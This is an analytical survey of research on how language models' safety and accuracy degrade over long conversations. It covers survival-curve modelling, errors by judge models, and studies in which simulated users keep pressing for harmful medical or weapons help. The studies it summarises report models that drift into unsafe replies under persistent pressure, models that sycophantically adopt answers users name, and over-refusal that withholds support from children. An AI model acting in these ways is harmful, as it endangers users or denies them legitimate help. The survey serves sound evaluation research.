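A simple model shows what recovery does to a curve. Suppose every conversation is either safe or unsafe at each turn. A safe conversation becomes unsafe at the next turn with chance a, and an unsafe one becomes safe again with chance b. If p(t) is the share that is safe at turn t, then

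p(t+1) = (1 − a) × p(t) + b × [1 − p(t)]

The share stops changing when as many conversations recover as fail, which happens at

p = b / (a + b)

Take a = 5% and b = 15%, and let every conversation start out safe. The safe share then settles at 75%, while the survival curve keeps falling:

| Turn | Safe at this turn | Never unsafe so far, S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 78% | 60% |
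| 20 | 75% | 36% |
| 40 | 75% | 13% |

By turn 20, the per-turn failure rate is flat at 25%, but the conversations still going well remain at risk. At every turn, 5% of the safe conversations turn unsafe, and an equal number of unsafe ones recover. The rate would also be flat at 25% if a quarter of conversations failed early and stayed unsafe while the rest never failed. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to follow individual conversations and count how often they turn unsafe and how often they recover.

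Each turn, the gap between the safe share and its final level is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.8 in this example. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same result for a model that repeatedly revises its own solutions. Convergence can be slow. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), it took ten rounds for most combinations of model and dataset to get close to their final level, and conversations from a dataset about refusals took longest. A ten-turn test may therefore end before the plateau begins.

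If b is zero, nothing recovers and the safe share eventually falls to zero. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five levels of risk instead of two states and assumes that agents can't recover from a violation. That assumption suits data leaks, which an agent can't undo, but it would be wrong for a test in which models often return to a correct answer.

Models of this kind can predict well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used one to simulate accuracy on mathematics questions at turn 10. The simulated accuracy was within 0.38% of the true accuracy for GPT-4.1 nano and within 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

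But it fits the *TAF-MED* results badly. Pooled over the eight models and with leaky replies counted as safe, a was 54% between turns 1 and 2 and 17% between turns 2 and 3, while b rose from 11% to 26%. If the earlier chances had stayed the same, 24% of replies at turn 3 would have been safe, but 47% were. The mismatch arises partly because the pool mixes strong and weak models. History may matter too, since 34% of the conversations whose first unsafe reply came at turn 2 recovered at turn 3, compared with 12.5% of those unsafe at both turns 1 and 2.

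### What judge errors do to the curve

A survival curve depends on the first reply that the judge flags, so one false alarm is enough to fail a conversation. If the judge wrongly flags a good reply with chance f, and its errors are independent across turns, the share of faultless conversations that it fails by turn t is

1 − (1 − f)^t

| False alarms per reply | 10 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
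| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies and its errors are independent, it would fail 18% of faultless 20-turn conversations and 63% of faultless 100-turn ones. The survival curve would look like that of a model with a constant hazard of 1% per turn. If the errors cluster, perhaps because the judge always misreads one model's way of refusing, fewer conversations fail falsely, but the comparison between models becomes unfair.

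Missed failures delay the recorded event. If a model stays unsafe after its first failure and the judge catches half of all unsafe replies, the recorded failure comes one turn late on average, provided that the conversation lasts long enough. Half of the first failures that happen at the last turn count as censored, because there is no later reply in which the judge could catch them. The delay also makes a constant hazard appear to rise. A true hazard of 5% at every turn would appear as 2.5% at turn 1, 3.7% at turn 2 and 4.3% at turn 3, because the later figures include failures that the judge missed at earlier turns. A researcher could easily mistake this for a model that gets worse as the conversation goes on.

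The judge may never record a failure that lasts for only one reply. If all failures are this short and the judge catches 80% of them, a true hazard of 5% per turn is measured as 4%, and the estimated survival curve is at 0.66 after ten turns instead of 0.60.

*Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints* simulates the same errors for the time until a tumour grows. Missing half of the true events made the median time 13 months too long, and false alarms at a specificity of 80% made it 6.4 months too short. With both errors together, the bias was 4.8 months because they partly cancelled out, though this doesn't make the individual event times more accurate.

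The physicians' labels in *TAF-MED* show how large these errors can be with a fairly good judge. GPT-4o caught 531 of the 582 unsafe replies, or 91%, and found at least one unsafe reply in 66.0% of the checked conversations, compared with the physicians' 70.5%. It was less accurate about when conversations first failed. The judge and the physicians each found 11 conversations that first failed at turn 3, but agreed on only seven. GPT-4o also missed 13 of the 46 recoveries from an unsafe second reply, so the figure of 495 recoveries is less certain than the overall failure rates.

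GPT-4o called two of 570 safe replies unsafe, a false-alarm rate of 0.35%. That rate hardly matters over three turns, but it would wrongly fail about 30% of faultless 100-turn conversations. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Over 100 turns, that means wrongly failing between 4% and 72% of faultless conversations. A long test therefore needs many more human-labeled good replies than a short one.

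### Checking and correcting the judge

Changing the judge is a quick way to see how much the results depend on it. Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade the same replies to 400 challenged answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 cases of sycophancy and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but only 29 cases were flagged by both. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), two models judged agent runs step by step. The smaller model flagged every clean run, while the larger one flagged none.

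When human labels are available, researchers can correct a per-turn failure rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For *TAF-MED*, the judge detected 91.2% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1.6% of all other replies, including leaky ones. Correcting for these errors gives failure rates of about 28%, 69% and 57% at the three turns, all slightly higher than the published rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their results, not just report it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the pass threshold. With the same judge, a developer who wants a true failure rate of at most 5% should require a recorded rate of at most about 6.1%, before allowing for sampling error.

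Hazards are harder to correct because errors affect both the count of events and the group still at risk, as Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021) point out for vaccine studies in *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*. A false alarm removes a conversation that hasn't failed from the at-risk group, and a missed failure keeps a failed conversation in it. Corrections also usually assume that the judge is equally accurate throughout, which *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* calls potentially unrealistic in a study of Alzheimer's disease. A judge has far more text to read at the hundredth reply than at the first, so the human-labelled sample should include replies from early and late turns.

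The most direct check is to have a person review the first flagged reply in each conversation. If it is a false alarm, the conversation stays at risk and the reviewer moves on to the next flag. This removes most false alarms and requires reading a few replies per conversation, but it can't find failures that the judge missed. Finding those requires reading a random sample of the replies that the judge passed as well.

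## How does the risk of a harmful reply change as a conversation gets longer?

When a user keeps pressing for something harmful, many models give unsafe replies more often later in the conversation than at the start. Most of the increase tends to come within the first few replies. Less is known about what happens after that, because most tests stop within ten turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, published by Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis in September 2026, is an exception that followed conversations for 51 replies.

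### A simulated user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful prompts: a request for specialized medical advice, such as medication doses, or a request for information on building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

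The study measures length by depth, which counts messages rather than turns. The opening prompt is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths and the user's follow-ups are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the 6th reply, and depth 101 is the 51st. The share of replies rated safe was:

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
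| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the 1st and 6th replies, but by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

The figures for the 6th reply come from branching conversations. Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every message, so one opening prompt produced a tree with 2,048 sixth replies. They built ten trees for each model and prompt. A full tree of 51 replies would be too large to generate, so for the long test they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and prompt.

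The first-reply rates are uncertain because each is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. The long test lists exactly the same first-reply rates, so it may not provide a separate estimate. The later decline is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

It's harder to know how far the result extends to other requests, because two prompts can't represent harmful requests in general. Salmani and Lewis say they wanted to show that such a decline can happen, not to estimate how common it is. The models are also far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and few real users would repeat a refused request 50 times.

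### Does a constant risk fit the decline?

The table gives per-turn rates rather than survival curves, but the two are equivalent if conversations never recover. We can therefore use the table to test a simple theory that assumes no recovery and a constant hazard.

Take Llama's medical conversations. The safe share fell from 100% at the 1st reply to 43% at the 6th, which means that (1 − h)^5 = 0.43 and the hazard h is about 15.5% per reply. If that hazard continued, the safe share at the 51st reply would be

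(1 − h)^50 = 0.43^10 ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02%. The study found 22%, about a thousand times as much. For the other five combinations of model and prompt, the same calculation predicts between 0.03% and 0.7%, and the observed shares were between 15% and 44%.

So at least one part of the theory is wrong. Unsafe conversations may recover, as in the two-state model. The conversations may also differ in risk in ways that the study didn't record, which is called heterogeneity. For example, a firm early refusal might protect some of them for good. Or the hazard itself may fall as the conversation goes on. Each of these can reproduce Llama's three figures:

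| Explanation | Chances that fit 100%, 43% and 22% | Conversations with no unsafe reply by the 51st |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Safe conversations turn unsafe 18% of the time, and unsafe ones recover 5% of the time | Almost none |
| Heterogeneity | 22% of conversations never fail, and the rest have a constant hazard of 23% and never recover | 22% |
| Falling hazard | The hazard averages 15.5% up to the 6th reply and 1.5% afterwards, with no recovery | 22% |

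The recovery and heterogeneity versions even give the same safe share at every reply t:

0.22 + 0.78 × 0.77^(t − 1)

The published percentages therefore can't show which is right, and the true share of clean conversations could be anywhere from zero to 22%.

Neither version fits perfectly, because both curves are almost flat from about the 20th reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a gradual decline that continues through the long conversations. I think a mixture of the explanations is more likely than any one alone.

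Llama Guard's errors could also keep the share of safe replies from reaching zero. If it missed a fifth of unsafe replies, that share would level off at about 20% even if every conversation had failed permanently. Salmani and Lewis used no human labels and leave checks with human reviewers or other classifiers to future work. They recommend that evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery afterwards. Their own labels cover every reply in each conversation, so they should be enough to calculate both.

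### Milder messages, worse replies

The model's replies kept getting worse even as the share of the simulated user's messages rated safe generally rose, so the decline doesn't seem to come from the user becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis ran both sides of the conversation through Llama Guard. Many of the user's early messages were rated unsafe, but after depth 30 to 40, or roughly the 15th to 20th reply, the share rated safe stayed near or above 50% for much of the remaining conversation.

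Salmani and Lewis suggest that a reply's safety depends on the conversation's history. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer replies, but they did not. Earlier requests and concessions stay in the text that the model reads, and a model that has already helped a little may be more likely to keep helping.

The researchers caution that a message Llama Guard rates as safe can still pursue the harmful goal through indirect wording or a reference to something said earlier. For example, "What comes after that?" is harmless by itself but not when the previous reply explained the first step of building a weapon. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that more explicit requests caused the decline, but it doesn't show that the accumulated history did. They also note that the judge sees the whole, increasingly adversarial conversation when it scores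 replies, which may affect its scores.

### Medical tests: an early drop, then little change

Tests of models on medical ethics also show safety falling most near the start of a conversation. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was about 9.5 at turn 1, 6.5 at turn 2 and 5.5 at turn 3, so the second drop was about a third the size of the first.

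Part of this decline comes from the questions themselves. In Liu and colleagues' printed example, the user starts with a harmless academic question, adds a creative framing at turn 2 and asks for something plainly harmful at turn 3. A model can score 10 at turn 1 without needing to refuse anything. To learn whether the earlier turns weakened the model, a researcher would also have to ask it the final question at the start of a new conversation.

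The models also differed widely, which the median doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9 at every turn, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed between 8 and 9. Three models with extra medical training scored below 4 by turn 3. Their low scores may be a side effect of that training. II-Medical-8B averaged 4.50, while Qwen3-8B, the general model it is based on, averaged 5.60.

I wouldn't take the flat curves for Claude and GPT-5 as proof that such models are safe in longer medical conversations. In *TAF-MED*, newer models from the same developers became much less safe after turn 1 when the user kept rewording a request for medication advice.

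Liu and colleagues also report the share of conversations in which all three replies scored above 2. If a score of 2 or less counts as failure, this share is S(3). It was above 85% for most of the commercial models and between 14% and 36% for the six medical models. On equivalent English tests, the share for the medical models was between 8% and 16%.

Real patients don't usually try to trick a chatbot. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) took patients' questions from 238 threads on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions, and gave them to five models in their original order. GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 0 for wrong, 50 for partly correct or 100 for correct. The scores measure correctness rather than harm, although an answer that was dangerously less urgent than the physician's scored 0.

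| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Questions 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

All five models scored lower on the second question than on the first, and their scores changed little after the third. Munnangi and Savage write that Llama's score fell at every turn, but its average for questions 4 to 6 is slightly above its score on question 3.

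The last column covers fewer threads than the other three. All 238 threads have at least three questions, but only 109 have a fourth, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth, which Munnangi and Savage call turn 5 because they count from 0. The first three columns cover the same threads, so a change in the threads can't explain the early drop, but it might explain the levelling off. If models did better on the kinds of cases that lead to long threads, the average could stay flat even while the answers within each thread got worse. Plotting the 40 longest threads on their own, starting at question 1, would show whether this happened, though the curve would be noisy with so few threads.

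Munnangi and Savage also tested whether models do worse on follow-up questions because of their own earlier mistakes. They replaced each model's previous answers with the physicians' answers and asked the follow-up questions again. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 47.3 to 50.8 on question 3, but GPT-5 fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Gemini's change wasn't statistically significant. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores drop mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

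That seems plausible, but the swap changed more than the accuracy of the earlier answers. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the swap also removed much of GPT-5's own explanation. The paper attributes 156% of GPT-5's drop to question difficulty. The share exceeds 100% because GPT-5 did worse with the physicians' answers than with its own, so the figure doesn't really divide the drop between causes.

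Wrong answers also came in clusters. After a wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one. Munnangi and Savage call this a cascade, but it would also happen if some threads were harder than others. The swap gives some support to the explanation that GPT-5's threads differed in difficulty, since better earlier answers should have helped if its own errors were causing the later ones.

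### When the failure is a refusal

A child-safety test called KIDBench shows that a model can get worse over a conversation by refusing too much. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) introduce the test in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, and it covers conversations with children aged 7 to 11. In its longer conversations, a model plays a child who asks five questions in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the child hears older students use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps asking what it means. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including content safety, emotional support and language suited to the child's age.

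Arif and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's scores and reported the points lost per turn. When told the child's age, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.22 points per turn, Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.21, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.03, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemma-4-31B each lost 0.01. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but didn't significantly change how fast the scores fell.

A steady decline or a sudden early drop could produce these slopes. If a score falls by one point at turn 2 and then stays the same through turn 5, the fitted line falls by 0.2 points per turn, close to the result for both Llama models. The average score at each turn would show which happened.

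Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to generic refusals and lost emotional support, particularly in the Llama models, rather than to more harmful content. When Llama-3.3-70B wasn't told the child's age, it lost 0.31 points per turn on emotional support and only 0.06 on content safety. The explanation fits the other models less well. In the same setting, content safety fell faster than any other quality in eight of the twelve models with published slopes. Qwen3-8B lost 0.19 points per turn on content safety and 0.07 on emotional support. Most of the other slopes were small, and false statements also lower the content-safety score, so those models didn't necessarily give children more harmful material.

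Because the studies score refusals differently, a model that refuses more often as a conversation goes on would appear to improve in Salmani and Lewis's test, where Llama Guard normally rates a flat refusal as safe, but would appear to get worse in KIDBench. The KIDBench scores come from one judge model, and Arif and colleagues haven't directly calibrated them against scores from human experts.

### What developers have published

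In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline at first but, "after many messages over a long period of time", giving an answer that violates its safeguards. In October 2025, it said that it had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

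A test that uses long conversations doesn't necessarily measure how risk grows with length. The GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI's November 2025 safety report for the model, describes offline tests that are typically very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models. This is a reasonable way to make a test difficult, but a good score shows that the new model can recover from those replies. It is weak evidence of how long the model would have stayed safe if it had written every reply itself.

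OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports progress on cases where the risk becomes clear only gradually. After an update, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after. If the 50% is a relative increase in the share of safe replies, at most two-thirds of the replies about suicide and self-harm were safe before the update, since a larger share would have risen above 100%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary chats were probably much safer.

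OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model would break content rules in real use. OpenAI takes a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the model rewrite the last reply in each one, and counts the violations. The card predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the release, would violate the harassment policy in about 8.6 per 100,000 turns.

An average like this can hide a serious problem in long conversations if few conversations are long. Suppose 99% of the sampled conversations are short, with 7.9 violations per 100,000 replies, and 1% are long, with ten times that rate. The overall rate would be only 8.6 per 100,000.

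None of the studies above tested the leading models of late 2026, and OpenAI hasn't broken down its reported gains by turn. There seems to be no public curve showing how often GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals give harmful replies as a chat gets longer. OpenAI could produce part of one by using the method in its GPT-5.6 card and grouping the rewritten replies by turn number. That would give a per-turn failure rate for real conversations, but not a hazard, because the new model writes only the last reply.

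## Is length itself the cause of failure?

Even a curve of failure rates by turn in real ChatGPT conversations wouldn't show why late replies go wrong. By turn 20 of a typical test, the user has pressed harder, the model has more text to process, that text includes its own earlier mistakes, and an adaptive tester has learned where the model is weak. The long test by Salmani and Lewis couldn't separate these factors. To separate them, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

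### User pressure

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulated mental-health patient, static and adaptive. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, including a newly sober father who wants the chatbot to be his secret sponsor, and played each patient for up to 20 turns against DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. Static patients followed a planned escalation whatever the model replied. For adaptive patients, a planner used each reply to choose where to push next. A conversation ended at its first breach, such as a promise that "you will definitely be fine", an offer to act as the patient's therapist, or approval of self-harm.

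The two versions had almost the same breach rate, 87.3% and 88%, but the mean turn of first breach fell from 9.21 with static patients to 4.64 with adaptive ones. Both means leave out the conversations that never failed, 19 of 150 in the static version and 18 of 150 in the adaptive one. If each of those counts as 20 turns without failure, the restricted mean survival time is 9.7 turns for static patients and 5.6 for adaptive ones. The gap shrinks only from 4.6 turns to 4.1, so the main finding holds.

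The omission matters more when comparing models. These are the static results, with the last column calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Conversations with a breach | Mean turn of breach, if any | Mean turns without failure, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 10.3 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 10.4 |

Grok-3 seems to fail soonest if we count only the conversations that failed, but over all conversations it lasted as long as Gemini and two turns longer than DeepSeek.

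The choice of patient also changed how the failure rate varied over the conversation. If the hazard had been constant, the same breach rates would have given a mean turn of breach a little over 7 in both versions. The actual mean was later with static patients and earlier with adaptive ones, so the same three models would appear to get riskier over the conversation in the static test and safer in the adaptive one. In the static version, the script partly determines the timing. For example, one patient spends the first six turns chatting about café work and a roommate, which gives the model little reason to fail.

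The adaptive patients knew more about the model's weak points and also pushed harder from the start. A researcher could separate these two effects by recording an adaptive patient's messages and sending them, unchanged, to a fresh copy of the model. Both copies would receive equally forceful messages, but only the first would have a patient who reacts to its replies.

Cheng and colleagues also used a single GPT-5.2 agent as planner and judge, so in the adaptive version the agent that planned each attack decided whether it had worked. They checked the logs for 20 patients by hand.

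### One message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the user is cooperative and only the number of messages changes. The researchers split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then says in separate messages how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

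Laban and colleagues found that, across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived one piece per turn than when it arrived whole. As a control, they put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original score. The rewording therefore explains little of the drop. On coding tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4 with the original instruction, 95.7 with the list and 68.1 with one piece per turn. Scores dropped even though the longer conversations had an advantage, since the model could attempt an answer at every turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

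The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini one piece per turn. Both models did worse with only two pieces, and finer splitting made no major difference. In a translation task, where each turn added two sentences of a German document, neither model got noticeably worse. Spreading a task over several turns seems to do harm when a later message changes what the right answer is, and much less when the model can handle each message separately.

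Laban and colleagues suggest that models guess at the missing details, answer too early and then rely on those answers. In one experiment that supports this, the user listed all the details again in a final message after the piecemeal conversation. GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange therefore still lowered the score by about 14 points, even though the latest message contained all the information.

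*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on medical multiple-choice questions, with 17 models including GPT-5.2. The model either saw all the options at once or started with two and saw one new wrong option per turn, choosing each time whether to keep its answer or switch. A model that ever leaves the correct answer fails the question, so the final score is a point on a survival curve.

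On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the average fell from 57.4% to 41.0%. Much of this drop came from three Qwen3 models, which finished at about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two question sets. Flipping a coin at every turn would give a score of 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three, so these models were probably choosing almost at random. Without them, the average loss on MedQA falls from 16.4 percentage points to about 7.5. GPT-5.2 lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points, depending on the question set.

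Some loss would occur even if the hazard were constant. A model that errs on 5% of two-way choices will fail 14% of questions that require three such choices in a row.

GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers removed the correct option, making "none of the above" the right answer. It kept that answer to the end on 69.5% of MedQA questions and about 49% of the others, compared with 76% to 90% when defending a correct option. Guo and colleagues report this as a loss of 21 to 35 points, but the losses appear to use the wrong baseline, because the paper's abstention table lists the same starting figures as its accuracy table for all 17 models. The final percentages don't depend on the baseline.

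### The model's own mistakes

GPT-4o's 14-point gap could come from its own wrong answers or from having more text to read. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by writing the conversation history themselves. Their task needs almost no skill. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the result is a per-turn measure and not a survival curve.

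The researchers filled the earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they decided which histories contained mistakes, harder cases can't explain the result, though they might in *ThReadMed-QA*.

When the history contains no errors, any decline in accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. The smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models declined, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Wrong totals in the history lowered the accuracy of all these models, and more wrong totals lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

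Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns also helped models without reasoning, but that only works if the task doesn't depend on those turns. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

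Reasoning didn't help in the piecemeal conversations, though. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-message scores, about the same as the other models. This is probably because a model can ignore its old answers in the addition task, but in the piecemeal tasks it has to reread the conversation and separate the user's requests from its own assumptions. The two reasoning models also wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

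Wrong sums are also very different from harmful replies. An equivalent safety experiment would put an unsafe reply in the history of half the conversations and a safe reply of similar length in the other half, then send the same request in both. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tests start from bad replies and have no safe replies for comparison, so they can't show how much the bad replies affect the next one.

The evidence is weaker for agents. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They had no matching runs without the early mistakes, so these failures might have happened anyway.

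### The wording of the test

A tester can also create a trend by accident if the messages differ between turns in unintended ways. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of problem in SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark. SycEval reports that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards, and it attributes the difference to timing.

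But an objection that comes before the answer has to propose an answer of its own. At the two mildest of SycEval's four levels, the later objection doesn't. At the mildest, it only says that the user thinks the model is wrong and asks whether it is sure. Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a later objection that names an answer, and measured the two effects separately. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the model ended up with the user's answer:

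| Model and question format | Naming an answer | Objecting early, when both versions name one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Every model was more likely to adopt an answer when the objection named it. When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones were less effective in three of the five comparisons, whereas SycEval found early objections more effective. The audit tested small models and SycEval tested commercial ones, so the audit can't show how much of SycEval's difference came from naming an answer. On mathematics questions, that difference was only about five percentage points (61.75% for early objections and 56.52% for late ones).

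The other problem is that SycEval puts an instruction to answer concisely in the objection. Moving it to the original question made Llama-3.1-8B give in 5.1 points less often but barely changed Qwen3-4B's result. The placement of this instruction has nothing to do with sycophancy, yet it can change the gap between two models.

Tests of long conversations can have a similar problem because many of them escalate. If the user first names a wrong answer at turn 4, the hazard may jump there even if length has no effect on the model. Shuffling the objections so that each is equally likely at every turn would remove this problem. If the messages only make sense in order, the tester can send the turn-4 message at turn 2 of a fresh conversation and see whether it causes failure as often.

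### The same question after harmless conversation

The cleanest test of length uses conversations in which the user doesn't pressure the model. A researcher sends each of a set of harmful requests at the start of a new conversation, then again after 10, 50 and 200 turns of ordinary talk about topics such as recipes and travel plans. Each conversation contains only one harmful request, so no earlier request can affect the result. Since nothing in the earlier turns prompts a failure, the per-turn failure rate at the harmful request is also the hazard. The judge should see only the request and the reply, because a long transcript might affect its labels.

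The test needs roughly 1,100 conversations at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. It also needs harmless requests as a comparison, because otherwise a model that refuses everything late in a conversation would look safer.

The closest published study is *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which compares models' answers to safety questions in the first and last rounds of extended dialogues. The models refused unsafe requests more often at the end than at the start, so length alone evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals. However, many of the models were playing an assigned character, which at first made them more willing to answer harmful requests. As the dialogue went on, they behaved more like models without a character, so some of the improvement may have come from losing the role. In dialogues centred on the character, the models also refused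 more harmless requests.

Even harmless text may lower performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. This happened even when the extra text was blank space, or when the researchers masked it so that the model couldn't read it but it still took up room.

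*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. It found that small models could retrieve a fact from 32,000 tokens of neutral text 96% to 99% of the time when the neutral text was visible, but only 48% to 54% when it was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between the parts a model can read, gaps that don't occur in training.

Blank space can also lower scores. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of blank space. A safety test should therefore use real conversation as its filler. The comparison has no results for ordinary text on these questions beyond 4,000 tokens, so longer text could lower scores more.

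Together with the results from error-free histories in the addition task, these results suggest that adding a moderate amount of harmless content to a conversation does little to reduce a capable model's performance, and that the content of a conversation matters more than its length. This is an inference from arithmetic, retrieval and quiz questions, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently with harmful requests after hundreds of turns.

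### Turns, tokens and minutes

Length can mean the number of turns, the number of tokens or the time that has passed, and the choice of measure can change how models rank. Suppose two models each have a 2% risk of failing per 1,000 tokens of conversation, but a turn takes 250 tokens with one and 1,000 with the other. After 20 turns, 90% of the first model's conversations are intact but only 67% of the second's, even though both models have the same share intact after any given number of tokens.

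If the risk is instead 2% per turn for both models, their curves match when plotted against turns, but the brief model now looks worse when they are plotted against tokens. At 5,000 tokens, the brief model has had 20 turns and 67% of its conversations are intact, while the wordy model has had five turns and 90% of its conversations are intact.

The shape of a curve can also change. If a model's replies get longer as a conversation goes on, a constant risk per token becomes a rising hazard per turn. In one self-checking experiment by Sinha and colleagues, Gemma 3 models rechecked their running total at every turn. Their accuracy improved in the early turns, so a short test would have shown only a benefit. But it collapsed more sharply later, because the extra writing used up the context window sooner.

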